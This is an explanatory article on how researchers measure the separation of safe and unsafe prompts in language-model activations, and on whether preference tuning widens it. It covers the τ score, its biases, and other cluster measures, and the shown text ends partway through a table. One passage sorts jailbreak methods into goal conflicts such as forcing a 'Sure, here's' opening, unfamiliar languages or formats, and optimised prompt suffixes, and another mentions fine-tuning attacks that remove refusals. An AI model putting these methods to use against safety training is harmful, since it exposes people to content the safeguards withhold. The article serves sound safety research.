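# Separation of safe and unsafe prompts in language-model activations, and the effect of preference tuning

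## What does it mean for safe and unsafe prompts to lie apart inside a model?

The separation of safe and unsafe prompts is how much a language model's internal activations differ between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. Activations are lists of numbers, so each prompt has a position in a space of several thousand dimensions, and harmful requests may gather in one region while harmless requests gather in another. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers want to know whether that training moves the two groups apart. A reliable link between distance and refusal would let them gauge a model's resistance to misuse without collecting and grading thousands of its answers. The measured separation depends heavily on which activations they read and where in the model.

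### From a prompt to a vector

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called a hidden state, so a prompt of 14 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 448 hidden states.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

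$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ plus the attention output. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention carries information from one token to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) works on one token at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, in which attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream and an MLP combines them into a feature for the bridge.

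The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the hidden state $h$ to a much longer vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. "MLP activations" usually means the long vector in the middle. It holds what one block computes, whereas the residual stream holds the accumulated output of every block so far. The two vectors differ in length and scale, so distances in one are not comparable with distances in the other. Work on separation uses both. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the layer-wise score τ (a prompt's distance from the average unsafe activation minus its distance from the average safe one) and computed it on MLP activations. The plots described below come from the residual stream.

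Researchers usually represent a prompt of many tokens with one vector, the hidden state at its last token. Attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole request. Jain and colleagues instead average over the answer, starting from the last token of the prompt. That average also reflects the model's own output, so it will differ between a refusal and a helpful answer simply because their text differs.

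"The last token" can refer to different positions, because chat models wrap each request in a template that adds a few marker tokens after the user's words. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compares the end of the user's instruction with the end of the template. At the end of the instruction, hidden states group by harmfulness, so a harmful prompt that the model answers still lies near the harmful prompts it refuses. At the end of the template, they group by refusal, and the same answered prompt lies nearer the harmless ones. Two teams can therefore both report on the last token while one measures the model's recognition of harm and the other measures its decision to refuse. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which adds more positions to choose from. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning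 Models* (2026) takes the vector at the start of the reasoning and again at the final answer.

The separation also depends on the layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with a learned direction for harm at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the cosine similarity stays near zero up to about layer 8, then climbs steadily through the middle layers and ends at roughly 0.4 or more. Benign prompts show no such rise. The same pattern appears in Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen models.

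### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and answers. The resulting model follows requests in general, including harmful ones. Safety fine-tuning later teaches it to refuse some requests.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the task with "Design a cycle" and "Design a bomb". The verb is the same, and only the object makes one request unsafe. But a request that mentions bombs can still be harmless, such as "Provide the history of bombs". A safety-tuned model should help with the cycle and the history but refuse to design the bomb, typically with some version of "I can't assist with that".

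The most direct method is supervised safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good answers: refusals for harmful requests, help for the rest. Unlearning adds a term that makes the bad answer less likely. Preference tuning works from judgments about answers, and five names recur:

- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a separate reward model on pairs of answers, then tunes the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from where it started.
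- DPO (direct preference optimization) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple classification-style loss can do the job without reinforcement learning.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. As *KTO* (2024) describes it, each answer carries only a label, desirable or undesirable.
- BCO (binary classifier optimization) also learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train a classifier to tell the two apart and treat its raw output as the reward.
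- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The DPO loss is worth writing out, because its form recurs in the theory of why separation might arise. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, give it for a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ as

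$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over the data. In this formula $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the copy holds the new model back. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one. Nothing in it mentions hidden states or the distance between prompts. Any separation it produces is a by-product.

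A published "chat" or "instruct" model has usually been through several stages of tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, documents an open pipeline that runs supervised tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics, coding and general chat. Comparing a published model with its base model shows the combined effect of all these stages, and safety data may be a small share of the data used in them.

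A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded or extended to make a safety-tuned model comply, and the attack success rate is the share of such prompts that get the harmful answer. Jain and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish attacks by how they get around the safety training. Some create a conflict between two goals, for instance by asking how to make a bomb and telling the model to start with "Sure, here's". Others put the request into a language or format that the safety data did not cover. Still others use optimization to find an addition to the prompt, readable or not, that prevents a refusal.

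### The plots that started it

In 2024 several groups studied where prompts lie in the activations of chat models. This research grew partly out of a study of safety prompts, which are short instructions, placed before the user's request, that tell the model to be careful. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated why these prompts work. Safety prompts might help a model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise it and the instruction might only make refusal more likely.

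Researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as "how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river" and "how to construct a false narrative to deceive others." They kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so that neither format nor length would distinguish the two groups. They ran the questions through eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters each and took the last token's hidden state at the top layer. Then they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the hidden states along the first two.

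Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions formed largely distinct clusters that a straight line could mostly separate. Adding a safety prompt shifted both clusters in roughly the same direction, towards the region where the model refuses, but did not make them noticeably easier to tell apart.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, reused the 200 questions and found clean separation in two Llama-2 chat models and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but much less in Gemma-7B. They attributed the difference to alignment, arguing that Gemma-7B had no explicit safety alignment. Their figures for Llama-2-7B and Gemma are not directly comparable. In Llama-2-7B, differences between the safe and unsafe groups accounted for 86% of the variance within the two plotted dimensions, while Gemma's figure of 8% refers to the full space. Those two dimensions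 held about half of Llama's variance, so its figure for the full space is at least 43%. The contrast is still large, but the models also come from different companies and differ in architecture and training data.

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) later compared two models from the same family. They proposed a theory in which preference losses themselves produce the separation, and motivated it with plots where safe and unsafe prompts form overlapping clouds in the Qwen2.5 base model but distinct ones in Qwen2.5-Instruct.

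Such plots suggest a separation but don't measure it, and they leave out most of the thousands of dimensions in the space. In the eight models of Zheng and colleagues, the first two components held between 23% and 55% of the variance, and when they plotted the third to sixth components instead, the two groups of prompts no longer separated well. PCA also picks out whatever varies most in the prompts it receives, whether or not that is harmfulness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts is therefore crucial, because harmfulness dominates the first components when the two sets match in other respects. With mismatched sets, the same plot could show differences in length or topic. Separation can also weaken when the harmless prompts touch on sensitive themes, as *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports using a different internal signal.

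Before-and-after plots are also hard to compare if each model gets its own PCA, because the axes are then different directions with different scales. A wider gap between safe and unsafe prompts in one plot need not mean a greater distance. Comparing the models requires a numerical measure of separation, computed the same way on the same prompts in each.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that safe and unsafe prompts lie apart inside a model can mean three things, each needing its own evidence: that the model's activations for the two groups can be told apart, that preference tuning moves them further apart, or that the distance between them protects the model.

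The weakest claim is that a classifier can use a model's activations to tell safe and unsafe prompts apart better than chance. The usual classifier is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Its standard score is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The claim holds even without safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes on three base models and on the aligned models derived from them. The probes scored 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models. The high scores on base models are not very surprising, because a model that predicts text well has to represent what the text is about, and harmful and benign prompts are often about different subjects.

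Showing that tuning widens the gap requires measuring the same model before and after. Probe scores are a poor guide because they start close to their ceiling. If a probe already sorts safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly, its score can hardly improve, even if the two groups move twice as far apart. Measures of distance or overlap have more room to change. *f-GRPO & Beyond*, by Haldar and colleagues, reports that the Bhattacharyya distance (a measure of how little two distributions overlap) in Qwen2.5-7B was 2.48 before alignment, 5.77 after DPO and 8.53 after BCO. This directly supports the claim in at least one model, though a rise after training does not by itself show which part of the training caused it.

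Neither kind of evidence so far establishes that separation protects a model against attacks, which is a claim about its behaviour. Haldar, Wang and colleagues report that models with more separation tend to suffer fewer successful attacks, but this correlation across tuned models doesn't show whether the separation itself protects them or something that occurs alongside it does.

How clearly a model separates harmful from harmless prompts does not always match how often it refuses the harmful ones. OpenChat-3.5, one of the eight models in the study by Zheng and colleagues, complied at least once in 20 attempts with 67 of the 100 harmful questions. Adding Llama-2's official safety prompt cut that number to 12, although safety prompts did not noticeably sharpen the division between the two groups of prompts. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after further tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B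 complied with more harmful requests, yet the two groups remained clearly separable. The evidence for that separation is a low-dimensional plot, with the limits just described. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar result by sorting activations into small regions. In instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, at the best-separated layers, 99% and 100% of harmful prompts fell into regions with no benign prompts. The models consistently refused the prompts in only 23 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions and 52 of Llama's 91, which suggests that the failures arise after the model has represented the request as harmful.

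## How is the layer-by-layer separation score computed?

Jain and colleagues use τ to calculate a number for each prompt at each layer, instead of judging by eye whether the prompts form two clusters. The calculation uses only averages and Euclidean (straight-line) distances, so it doesn't require training a classifier. But τ depends on more than how far apart the groups are. It is also affected by the overall size of the activations and the number of prompts in the sample, among other things.

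### From answer tokens to a pair of curves

The model reads a prompt $x$ and produces an answer. At layer $\ell$, Jain and colleagues take the MLP activations (the long middle vector, after the nonlinear function) at $q$ consecutive positions and average them:

$$\bar a_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=k}^{k+q-1} a_\ell(x)[i]$$

Here $k$ is the position of the last prompt token. The model predicts the first answer token at that position, so the sum runs over the positions where it predicts answer tokens 1 to $q$.

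The paper's formula sums $q$ terms but divides by $q-1$. Jain and colleagues evidently meant to divide by $q$, because an appendix sets $q=1$, which would make the printed formula divide by zero. Dividing by $q-1$ would inflate a 20-token average by about 5% and double a 2-token average.

Averaging these vectors over all safe prompts gives the safe centroid $\mu^S_\ell$, and averaging over all unsafe prompts gives the unsafe centroid $\mu^U_\ell$. Each layer has its own pair. The score of a prompt is then

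$$\tau_\ell(x) = \lVert \bar a_\ell(x) - \mu^U_\ell \rVert - \lVert \bar a_\ell(x) - \mu^S_\ell \rVert$$

τ is positive for a prompt closer to the safe centroid, negative for one closer to the unsafe centroid, and zero for one equally far from both.

The last step is to average τ separately over the safe and unsafe prompts and plot both averages against the layer number for each model. The distance between the two curves at a given layer is the separation gap. Where the curves overlap, τ does not distinguish the groups. In the safety-tuned models that Jain and colleagues examined, the gap is clearest in the deeper layers.

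### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions, and four prompts produced the activations below. The average activation is (3, 0) for the two safe prompts and (−3, 0) for the two unsafe ones.

| Activation | Group | Distance to unsafe centroid | Distance to safe centroid | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | safe | 5.10 | 1.41 | 3.68 |
| (4, −1) | safe | 7.07 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
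| (−2, 1) | unsafe | 1.41 | 5.10 | −3.68 |
| (−4, −1) | unsafe | 1.41 | 7.07 | −5.66 |

The safe prompts have an average τ of 4.67 and the unsafe ones −4.67, so the separation gap is 9.34. A new prompt at (0.5, 1) lies 3.64 from the unsafe centroid and 2.69 from the safe one, so its τ is about 0.95, which is on the safe side but close to the boundary.

A little algebra makes the behaviour of τ easier to see. Let $D$ be the distance between the centroids, and let $r_U$ and $r_S$ be a prompt's distances from the unsafe and safe centroids. Let $t$ be the prompt's position along the line through the centroids, measured from the midpoint towards the safe side. The difference of the squared distances, $r_U^2 - r_S^2$, equals $2Dt$. Dividing by $r_U + r_S$ gives

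$$\tau = \frac{2Dt}{r_U + r_S}$$

For the prompt at (2, 1), this is 2 × 6 × 2 divided by 6.51, or 3.68 again. The numerator depends only on the prompt's position along one line, but the denominator depends on its distance from the centroids in every direction, including thousands unrelated to the difference between the groups. Moving a prompt directly away from the line therefore brings its τ closer to zero, even though the prompt is just as safe as measured by the numerator.

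### Scale, ceiling and spread

Doubling every activation in the example moves the centroids to (6, 0) and (−6, 0) and the first prompt to (4, 2). The prompt's τ and the gap both double, with τ rising to 7.37. But the relative positions of the points don't change, so any classifier that worked before would work equally well after rescaling.

This matters because a network can often change the scale of its activations with little or no effect on its output. Llama's MLP, for instance, computes two projections of the hidden state, passes one through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two entry by entry, and maps the product back with a third matrix. Doubling the weights of the other projection and halving those of the third matrix would double the MLP activations, and therefore τ, but leave the model's output exactly the same for every prompt.

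*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each block normalises the vector it receives from the residual stream, so its computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its size. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the norm (length) of residual-stream vectors grew across the analysed layers by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A τ curve computed from these vectors could rise by the same factors even if the angles between prompts never changed.

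Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rescaled every activation to length 1 in *Skin-Deep*, a method for judging from activations how fragile a model's refusals are. Harmful and benign prompts were still separated, so scale alone does not explain the separation. But comparing τ between layers or models requires a similar check, because a larger τ may reflect larger activations rather than wider separation. Dividing the gap by $D$ is a simple correction for overall scale.

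τ also has a ceiling. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from a prompt to the unsafe centroid can't be longer than the route through the safe centroid, so $r_U \le r_S + D$ and τ never exceeds $D$. The same argument in reverse keeps it above $-D$. The gap between the two groups is therefore at most $2D$, which is 12 in the example. A prompt at (10, 0) already reaches the maximum of 6, and a prompt at (100, 0) scores no higher.

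In practice, τ may stay far below this ceiling because of spread. Let $R$ be the typical distance of a group's prompts from their own centroid. With thousands of dimensions, and spread in many of them, most of that distance will be perpendicular to the one line that joins the centroids. A typical safe prompt then lies $R$ from its own centroid and $\sqrt{R^2 + D^2}$ from the other, so that

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{R^2 + D^2} - R \approx \frac{D^2}{2R} \quad \text{when } R \text{ is much larger than } D$$

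With $D = 10$ and $R = 100$, τ is about 0.5, a twentieth of its ceiling. Doubling $D$ to 20 quadruples τ to about 2, while halving $R$ to 50 with the centroids fixed doubles it to about 1. So the gap can double after training without the distance between the centroids doubling. The centroids may have moved apart by less, or the prompts may have gathered more tightly around centroids that did not move.

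Unequal spread makes the curves lopsided. If $D$ stays at 10 and the safe group's $R$ stays at 100, but the unsafe group's $R$ shrinks from 100 to 5, the safe average stays at 0.5 while the unsafe average drops from −0.5 to about −6.2. The gap grows from 1 to 6.7 even though neither centroid has moved. On a plot, the unsafe curve would drop well below zero while the safe curve stayed close to it, which could be misread as the unsafe prompts moving away from the safe ones.

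### Scoring prompts against their own average

The two definitions don't specify whether the prompts being scored were also used to compute the centroids. If they were, even two groups with no real difference will show a gap. Each prompt makes up $1/n$ of its own group's centroid, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the group, so it moves that centroid slightly towards itself without affecting the other centroid.

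The size of the effect is easy to work out for an idealised case. Suppose both groups come from the same distribution, with independent spread σ (a standard deviation) in each of $d$ dimensions. The expected squared distances of a safe prompt from the two estimated centroids are

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_S^2 = d\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,r_U^2 = d\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

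They differ by $2d\sigma^2/n$. Dividing by $r_U + r_S$, which is about $2\sigma\sqrt d$, gives the safe prompt an average τ of $\sigma\sqrt d/n$. Unsafe prompts get the same value with a minus sign, and the spurious gap is

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{2\sqrt d\,\sigma}{n}$$

The spurious gap matters at realistic values of $d$ and $n$. The middle vector of Llama-2-7B's MLP has 11,008 entries, according to the architecture listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024). Groups of about 100 prompts are common. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs, and Jain and colleagues wrote 500 prompts per group for Llama, then drew an evaluation subset of 100 from them. With $d = 11{,}008$ and $n = 100$, the spurious gap is about 2σ. With 500 prompts per group, it falls to 0.4σ.

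The 2σ artefact can be much larger than the contribution of a real difference between the groups. If the groups differed by 5σ along a single direction, a classifier using that direction would sort more than 99% of prompts correctly. But $R$ is about 105σ here, so by the formula for large spread this difference would add only $25/105$, or about 0.24σ, to the gap, and the artefact would be almost nine times as large.

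These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of the error in any published curve, because real activations have correlated dimensions, some of which vary far more than others. The effect also shrinks quickly as models get smaller and datasets get larger. Jain and colleagues' synthetic experiment used an MLP width of 768 and test sets of 1,000 samples, for which the same formula gives under 0.06σ.

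Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot et al., 2020) shows that a squared distance estimated from noisy data equals, on average, the true squared distance plus a term for the noise, so even two identical patterns appear to be some distance apart. In one simulation, the data were pure noise with slightly correlated errors, and a comparison using the biased distances favoured one of two candidate models in about 77% of runs. With unbiased distances, the comparison favoured each model equally often.

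Their remedy is to multiply only estimates from independent portions of the data, so that no noise term is multiplied by itself. For τ, the equivalent is to compute the centroids from one half of the prompts and score the other half. If the safe and unsafe groups have the same distribution, their held-out prompts then have the same expected scores against the two centroids, so the expected gap is exactly zero whatever the distribution's shape. Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues find that with two portions, the part of the variance due to noise alone doubles.

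Individual τ values can still be unreliable with held-out scoring. If one centroid is computed from fewer prompts, it contains more noise and lies slightly farther from every held-out prompt. In the idealised Llama case, computing the centroids from 500 safe and 100 unsafe prompts would raise τ by about 0.4σ for every held-out prompt, safe or unsafe. The gap between the two groups would remain, but τ would change sign for some borderline prompts.

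Another way to check τ is to reassign the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random, recompute the centroids and see how much gap remains. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses a baseline with randomly permuted labels when it compares concept directions with the weights of linear classifiers. It also adds a 50/50 split, because using the same examples for both could inflate the agreement. Choosing the best of many layers can also inflate a score, since it raises even a meaningless direction's score above chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares its best-layer score with the best-layer score of a meaningless direction. Anyone who reports τ only for the layer with the widest gap should likewise select the widest layer again after shuffling the labels.

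The effect of scoring a measure on the same prompts used to fit it will vary with the measure. Lee and colleagues fitted directions on half of their prompts, then measured how many standard deviations separated harmful from benign prompts along those directions in each half. Across fourteen models, the separation was on average only 0.07 standard deviations higher in the fitted half, and in the held-out half it was at least 1.69 for every model. This is reassuring about the separation itself, but less so about τ, because centroids are computed directly from the harmful and benign labels. Lee and colleagues' method finds its directions without those labels, by contrasting a tuned model's variance with its base model's, so it has less opportunity to fit chance differences between the groups.

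### How much of the gap comes from the answer

Averaging over answer tokens creates a different problem, because the score can then partly reflect the text of the answers and not just the prompts. More data cannot fix this. In Jain and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the correct answer to every unsafe prompt is a single "null" token repeated for the full length of the answer, which is 15 to 25 tokens. In a 20-token average, only the first position comes before any answer text. At the other 19, the model is processing its own answer, which for unsafe prompts is always the same token. Refusals from real chat models vary more, but many still open with nearly the same words.

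Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation were the sum of a part due to the prompt and a part due to the answer. Write $p_S$ and $p_U$ for the average prompt parts of the two groups, and $c_S$ and $c_U$ for the average answer parts. The difference between the centroids would be

$$\mu^S - \mu^U = (p_S - p_U) + \frac{q-1}{q}\,(c_S - c_U)$$

Even if the model represented safe and unsafe prompts identically, so that $p_S = p_U$, the second term would keep the centroids apart. Identical refusals also reduce the spread of the unsafe group, which widens the gap further through $R$. In a real model, the contributions of the prompt and the response can't be separated this cleanly, because attention mixes information from the prompt into every later position. Still, part of the gap will reflect what the model wrote rather than how it represented the prompt.

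The gap then partly measures refusal. A model that refuses more unsafe prompts produces more of the shared refusal text, and this alone is likely to widen its gap, so finding that models with wider gaps refuse more often would be close to circular. Successful jailbreak prompts create the opposite problem, because the model gives a real answer and the text of that answer may pull the prompt's average towards the safe group.

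In the synthetic experiment, all the safety-tuned versions output the null token at least 99.6% of the time on ordinary unsafe test prompts, so differences in how often they refused cannot explain why some tuning methods gave wider gaps than others. Such differences could still affect the comparison with the model before safety tuning, because that model had not learned to answer unsafe prompts with the null token.

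The distinction matters because whether a model recognises harm and whether it refuses can vary separately. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering along their harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harmfulness. They also report that fine-tuning attacks that reverse refusals have little effect on the model's internal judgment of harm. After such an attack, a τ averaged over answer tokens could shrink because the refusals had gone, even if the model recognised harmful requests as well as before.

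Setting $q = 1$ removes the answer text, as Jain and colleagues do when they study the shape of the clusters. The remaining position is where the model is about to begin its answer, so the activation may still reflect a decision to refuse. An activation read at the end of the user's instruction, before the closing template tokens, is less tied to that decision, but not independent of it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) took a harm reading there and a refusal reading at the end of the template. On a scale set by the standard deviation of 10,000 benign prompts, the refusal reading averaged between 6.3 and 8.3 for requests the model refused and between 2.5 and 3.1 for those it answered. The harm reading was also higher for refused requests, so even an activation taken before the template closes can partly predict whether the model will refuse.

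Researchers can also average over the prompt's own tokens. In five models, Lee and colleagues found weak separation at the first token, but substantial separation at the last token and in the average over the whole prompt, so activations for safe and unsafe prompts already differ before the model writes an answer. To find out how much the answer adds, a researcher could compute τ twice on the same prompts, once from prompt tokens and once from answer tokens, or feed the model identical answer text after every prompt. Using identical text also helps when comparing a base model with its tuned version. The two would otherwise write different answers, and the difference between their averages would reflect both the change in the model and the change in the text.

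## What other measures of separation are used, and when do they disagree?

Safety researchers have borrowed several formulas that statisticians were using to score clusters decades earlier. Most of these divide a distance by a spread, so unlike τ, they don't depend on the overall size of the activations. They still sometimes disagree about which of two models separates safe and unsafe prompts more, mostly because of what each formula leaves out.

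### Distance divided by spread

As before, $D$ is the distance between the safe and unsafe centroids. Let $N$ be the total number of prompts, and let $W$ be the sum of every prompt's squared distance from its own group's centroid. The spread is $R = \sqrt{W/N}$, and $D/R$ is the simplest scale-free measure of separation. At $D/R = 2$, the centroids are twice as far apart as a typical prompt is from its own centroid.

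Three established indices carry much the same information. For two groups, the Xie–Beni index (XBI), the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) and the Davies–Bouldin index (DBI) are

$$\mathrm{XBI} = \frac{W}{N D^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{B}{W}(N-2), \qquad \mathrm{DBI} = \frac{S_S + S_U}{D}$$

In the second formula, $B = n_S\lVert\mu^S-\mu\rVert^2 + n_U\lVert\mu^U-\mu\rVert^2$, where $n_S$ and $n_U$ are the group sizes and $\mu$ is the average of all prompts. In the third, $S_S$ and $S_U$ are the average distances of safe and unsafe prompts from their own centroids. CHI rises as separation improves, while the other two fall. XBI equals $(R/D)^2$, and DBI is close to $2R/D$.

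The four-prompt example used for τ had $D = 6$ and every prompt at distance 1.41 from its own centroid, which gives $D/R = 4.24$, XBI = 0.056, CHI = 9 and DBI = 0.47. Stretching the second coordinate of every prompt by a factor of ten leaves the centroids in place but raises $R$ to about 10, so $D/R$ falls to 0.60 and CHI to 0.18. These values indicate much weaker separation, even though the first coordinate still sorts all four prompts perfectly.

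These formulas add up spread in every direction, including the thousands of directions in a real model that have nothing to do with safety. In the earlier example, the two groups are 5σ apart along one of 11,008 dimensions and barely overlap along it, but $D/R$ is only about 0.05.

Sample size also affects these measures. Two groups with no real difference still have slightly different centroids, for the same reason that τ shows a spurious gap. For such groups, in the idealised case where spread is equal and independent in every dimension, $(D/R)^2$ averages about $4/N$ instead of zero. CHI corrects for this and averages about 1 at any sample size. But when the groups do differ, CHI grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so a CHI from 1,000 prompts is not comparable with one from 200.

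Because XBI and CHI use squared distances, a single outlying prompt can dominate them. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one that is $50R$ from its centroid would raise $R^2$ by a factor of 3.5 and cut both $(D/R)^2$ and CHI to less than a third. DBI uses unsquared distances and would change by only about 5%.

### Comparing prompts with each other

The silhouette coefficient does without centroids. For each prompt $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its group and $b(x)$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Then

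$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max(a(x),\,b(x))}$$

and the usual summary is the average over all prompts. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0.53 in the unstretched example. Since no prompt contributes to its own reference point, two identical groups score about zero, so the silhouette avoids the bias described above.

Silhouettes tend to be low in high dimensions. If the spread covers many dimensions, two prompts from the same group lie about $\sqrt2R$ apart and two from different groups about $\sqrt{2R^2+D^2}$. Even at $D/R = 1$, the silhouette is then only about 0.18. A good classifier would make almost no errors on such data, though a cluster analyst might take the low silhouette as a sign of weak structure.

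The Dunn index looks at extremes only:

$$\mathrm{Dunn} = \frac{\text{smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe prompt}}{\text{largest distance between two prompts of the same group}}$$

Adding prompts can lower the index but never raise it, because the numerator can only shrink and the denominator can only grow. A single harmless question mislabelled as unsafe can bring the index close to zero. It is therefore a reasonable worst-case check on carefully labelled prompts, but a poor basis for comparing studies.

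### Overlap and classification

For two Gaussian groups with covariance matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_U$, whose average is $\Sigma$, the Bhattacharyya distance is

$$D_B = \tfrac18(\mu^S-\mu^U)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^S-\mu^U) + \tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_S\,\det\Sigma_U}}$$

The first term is a centroid distance scaled by the spread in each direction, so stretching an axis doesn't change it. The second term measures how much the two clouds differ in size and shape. For example, two round clouds in a plane with the same centre, one ten times as wide as the other, have $D_B \approx 1.6$, even though their centroid distance is zero and a linear classifier could do no better than guess. A rise in $D_B$ may therefore come from one group contracting, for instance because the model now treats all harmful requests alike, rather than from the groups moving apart.

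$D_B$ requires a covariance matrix for each group, and that matrix is singular when the group has no more prompts than dimensions. The formula then gives infinity or is undefined, so researchers reduce the number of dimensions first. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues apply PCA to the last hidden state of the final token and appear to compute $D_B$ between the clusters along the first two components.

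Projecting onto fewer dimensions can only lower the true $D_B$, so a low value in the plotted plane doesn't rule out a high one in the full space. Tuning could also raise the plotted $D_B$ without changing the overlap in the full space, if it increased the variance along the direction that separates the groups enough for PCA to rank that direction among the top two.

The last measure is the AUROC of a linear probe. If the probe gives prompt $x$ a harm score $f(x)$, then

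$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_S n_U}\sum_{u}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_u) > f(x_s)\big]$$

where $u$ runs over unsafe prompts and $s$ over safe ones, and ties count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so a few extreme test prompts do little damage. But AUROC means little on the prompts used to train the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 200 points perfectly even if their labels are random.

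The table shows how each measure responds to four changes in the data.

| Measure | Doubling all activations | Adding prompts | One extreme prompt | Projecting to two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | doubles it | reduces an upward bias | small effect | can only lower it |
| $D/R$ and XBI | no effect | reduces the same bias | large effect | can raise or lower separation |
| Calinski–Harabasz | no effect | raises it | large effect | can raise or lower separation |
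| Davies–Bouldin | no effect | reduces the same bias | small effect | can raise or lower separation |
| Silhouette | no effect | little effect | small effect | can raise or lower separation |
| Dunn | no effect | can only lower it | large effect | can raise or lower separation |
| Bhattacharyya | no effect | makes the covariances usable | large effect | can only lower it |
| Probe AUROC | no effect if standardised | improves the probe | small effect | usually lowers it |

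### Reading a Bhattacharyya distance as an error rate

A $D_B$ of 5.77 is hard to interpret by itself, but it has a useful link to classification. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-D_B}$$

If the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, $D_B$ determines the error rate and AUROC exactly. The groups lie $\Delta = \sqrt{8D_B}$ standard deviations apart, the error rate is $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies these formulas to three distances that Haldar and colleagues report.

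| Model | $D_B$ | Error at most | Error, equal covariances | AUROC, equal covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before tuning | 1.16 | 16% | 6.4% | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before tuning | 2.48 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.999 |
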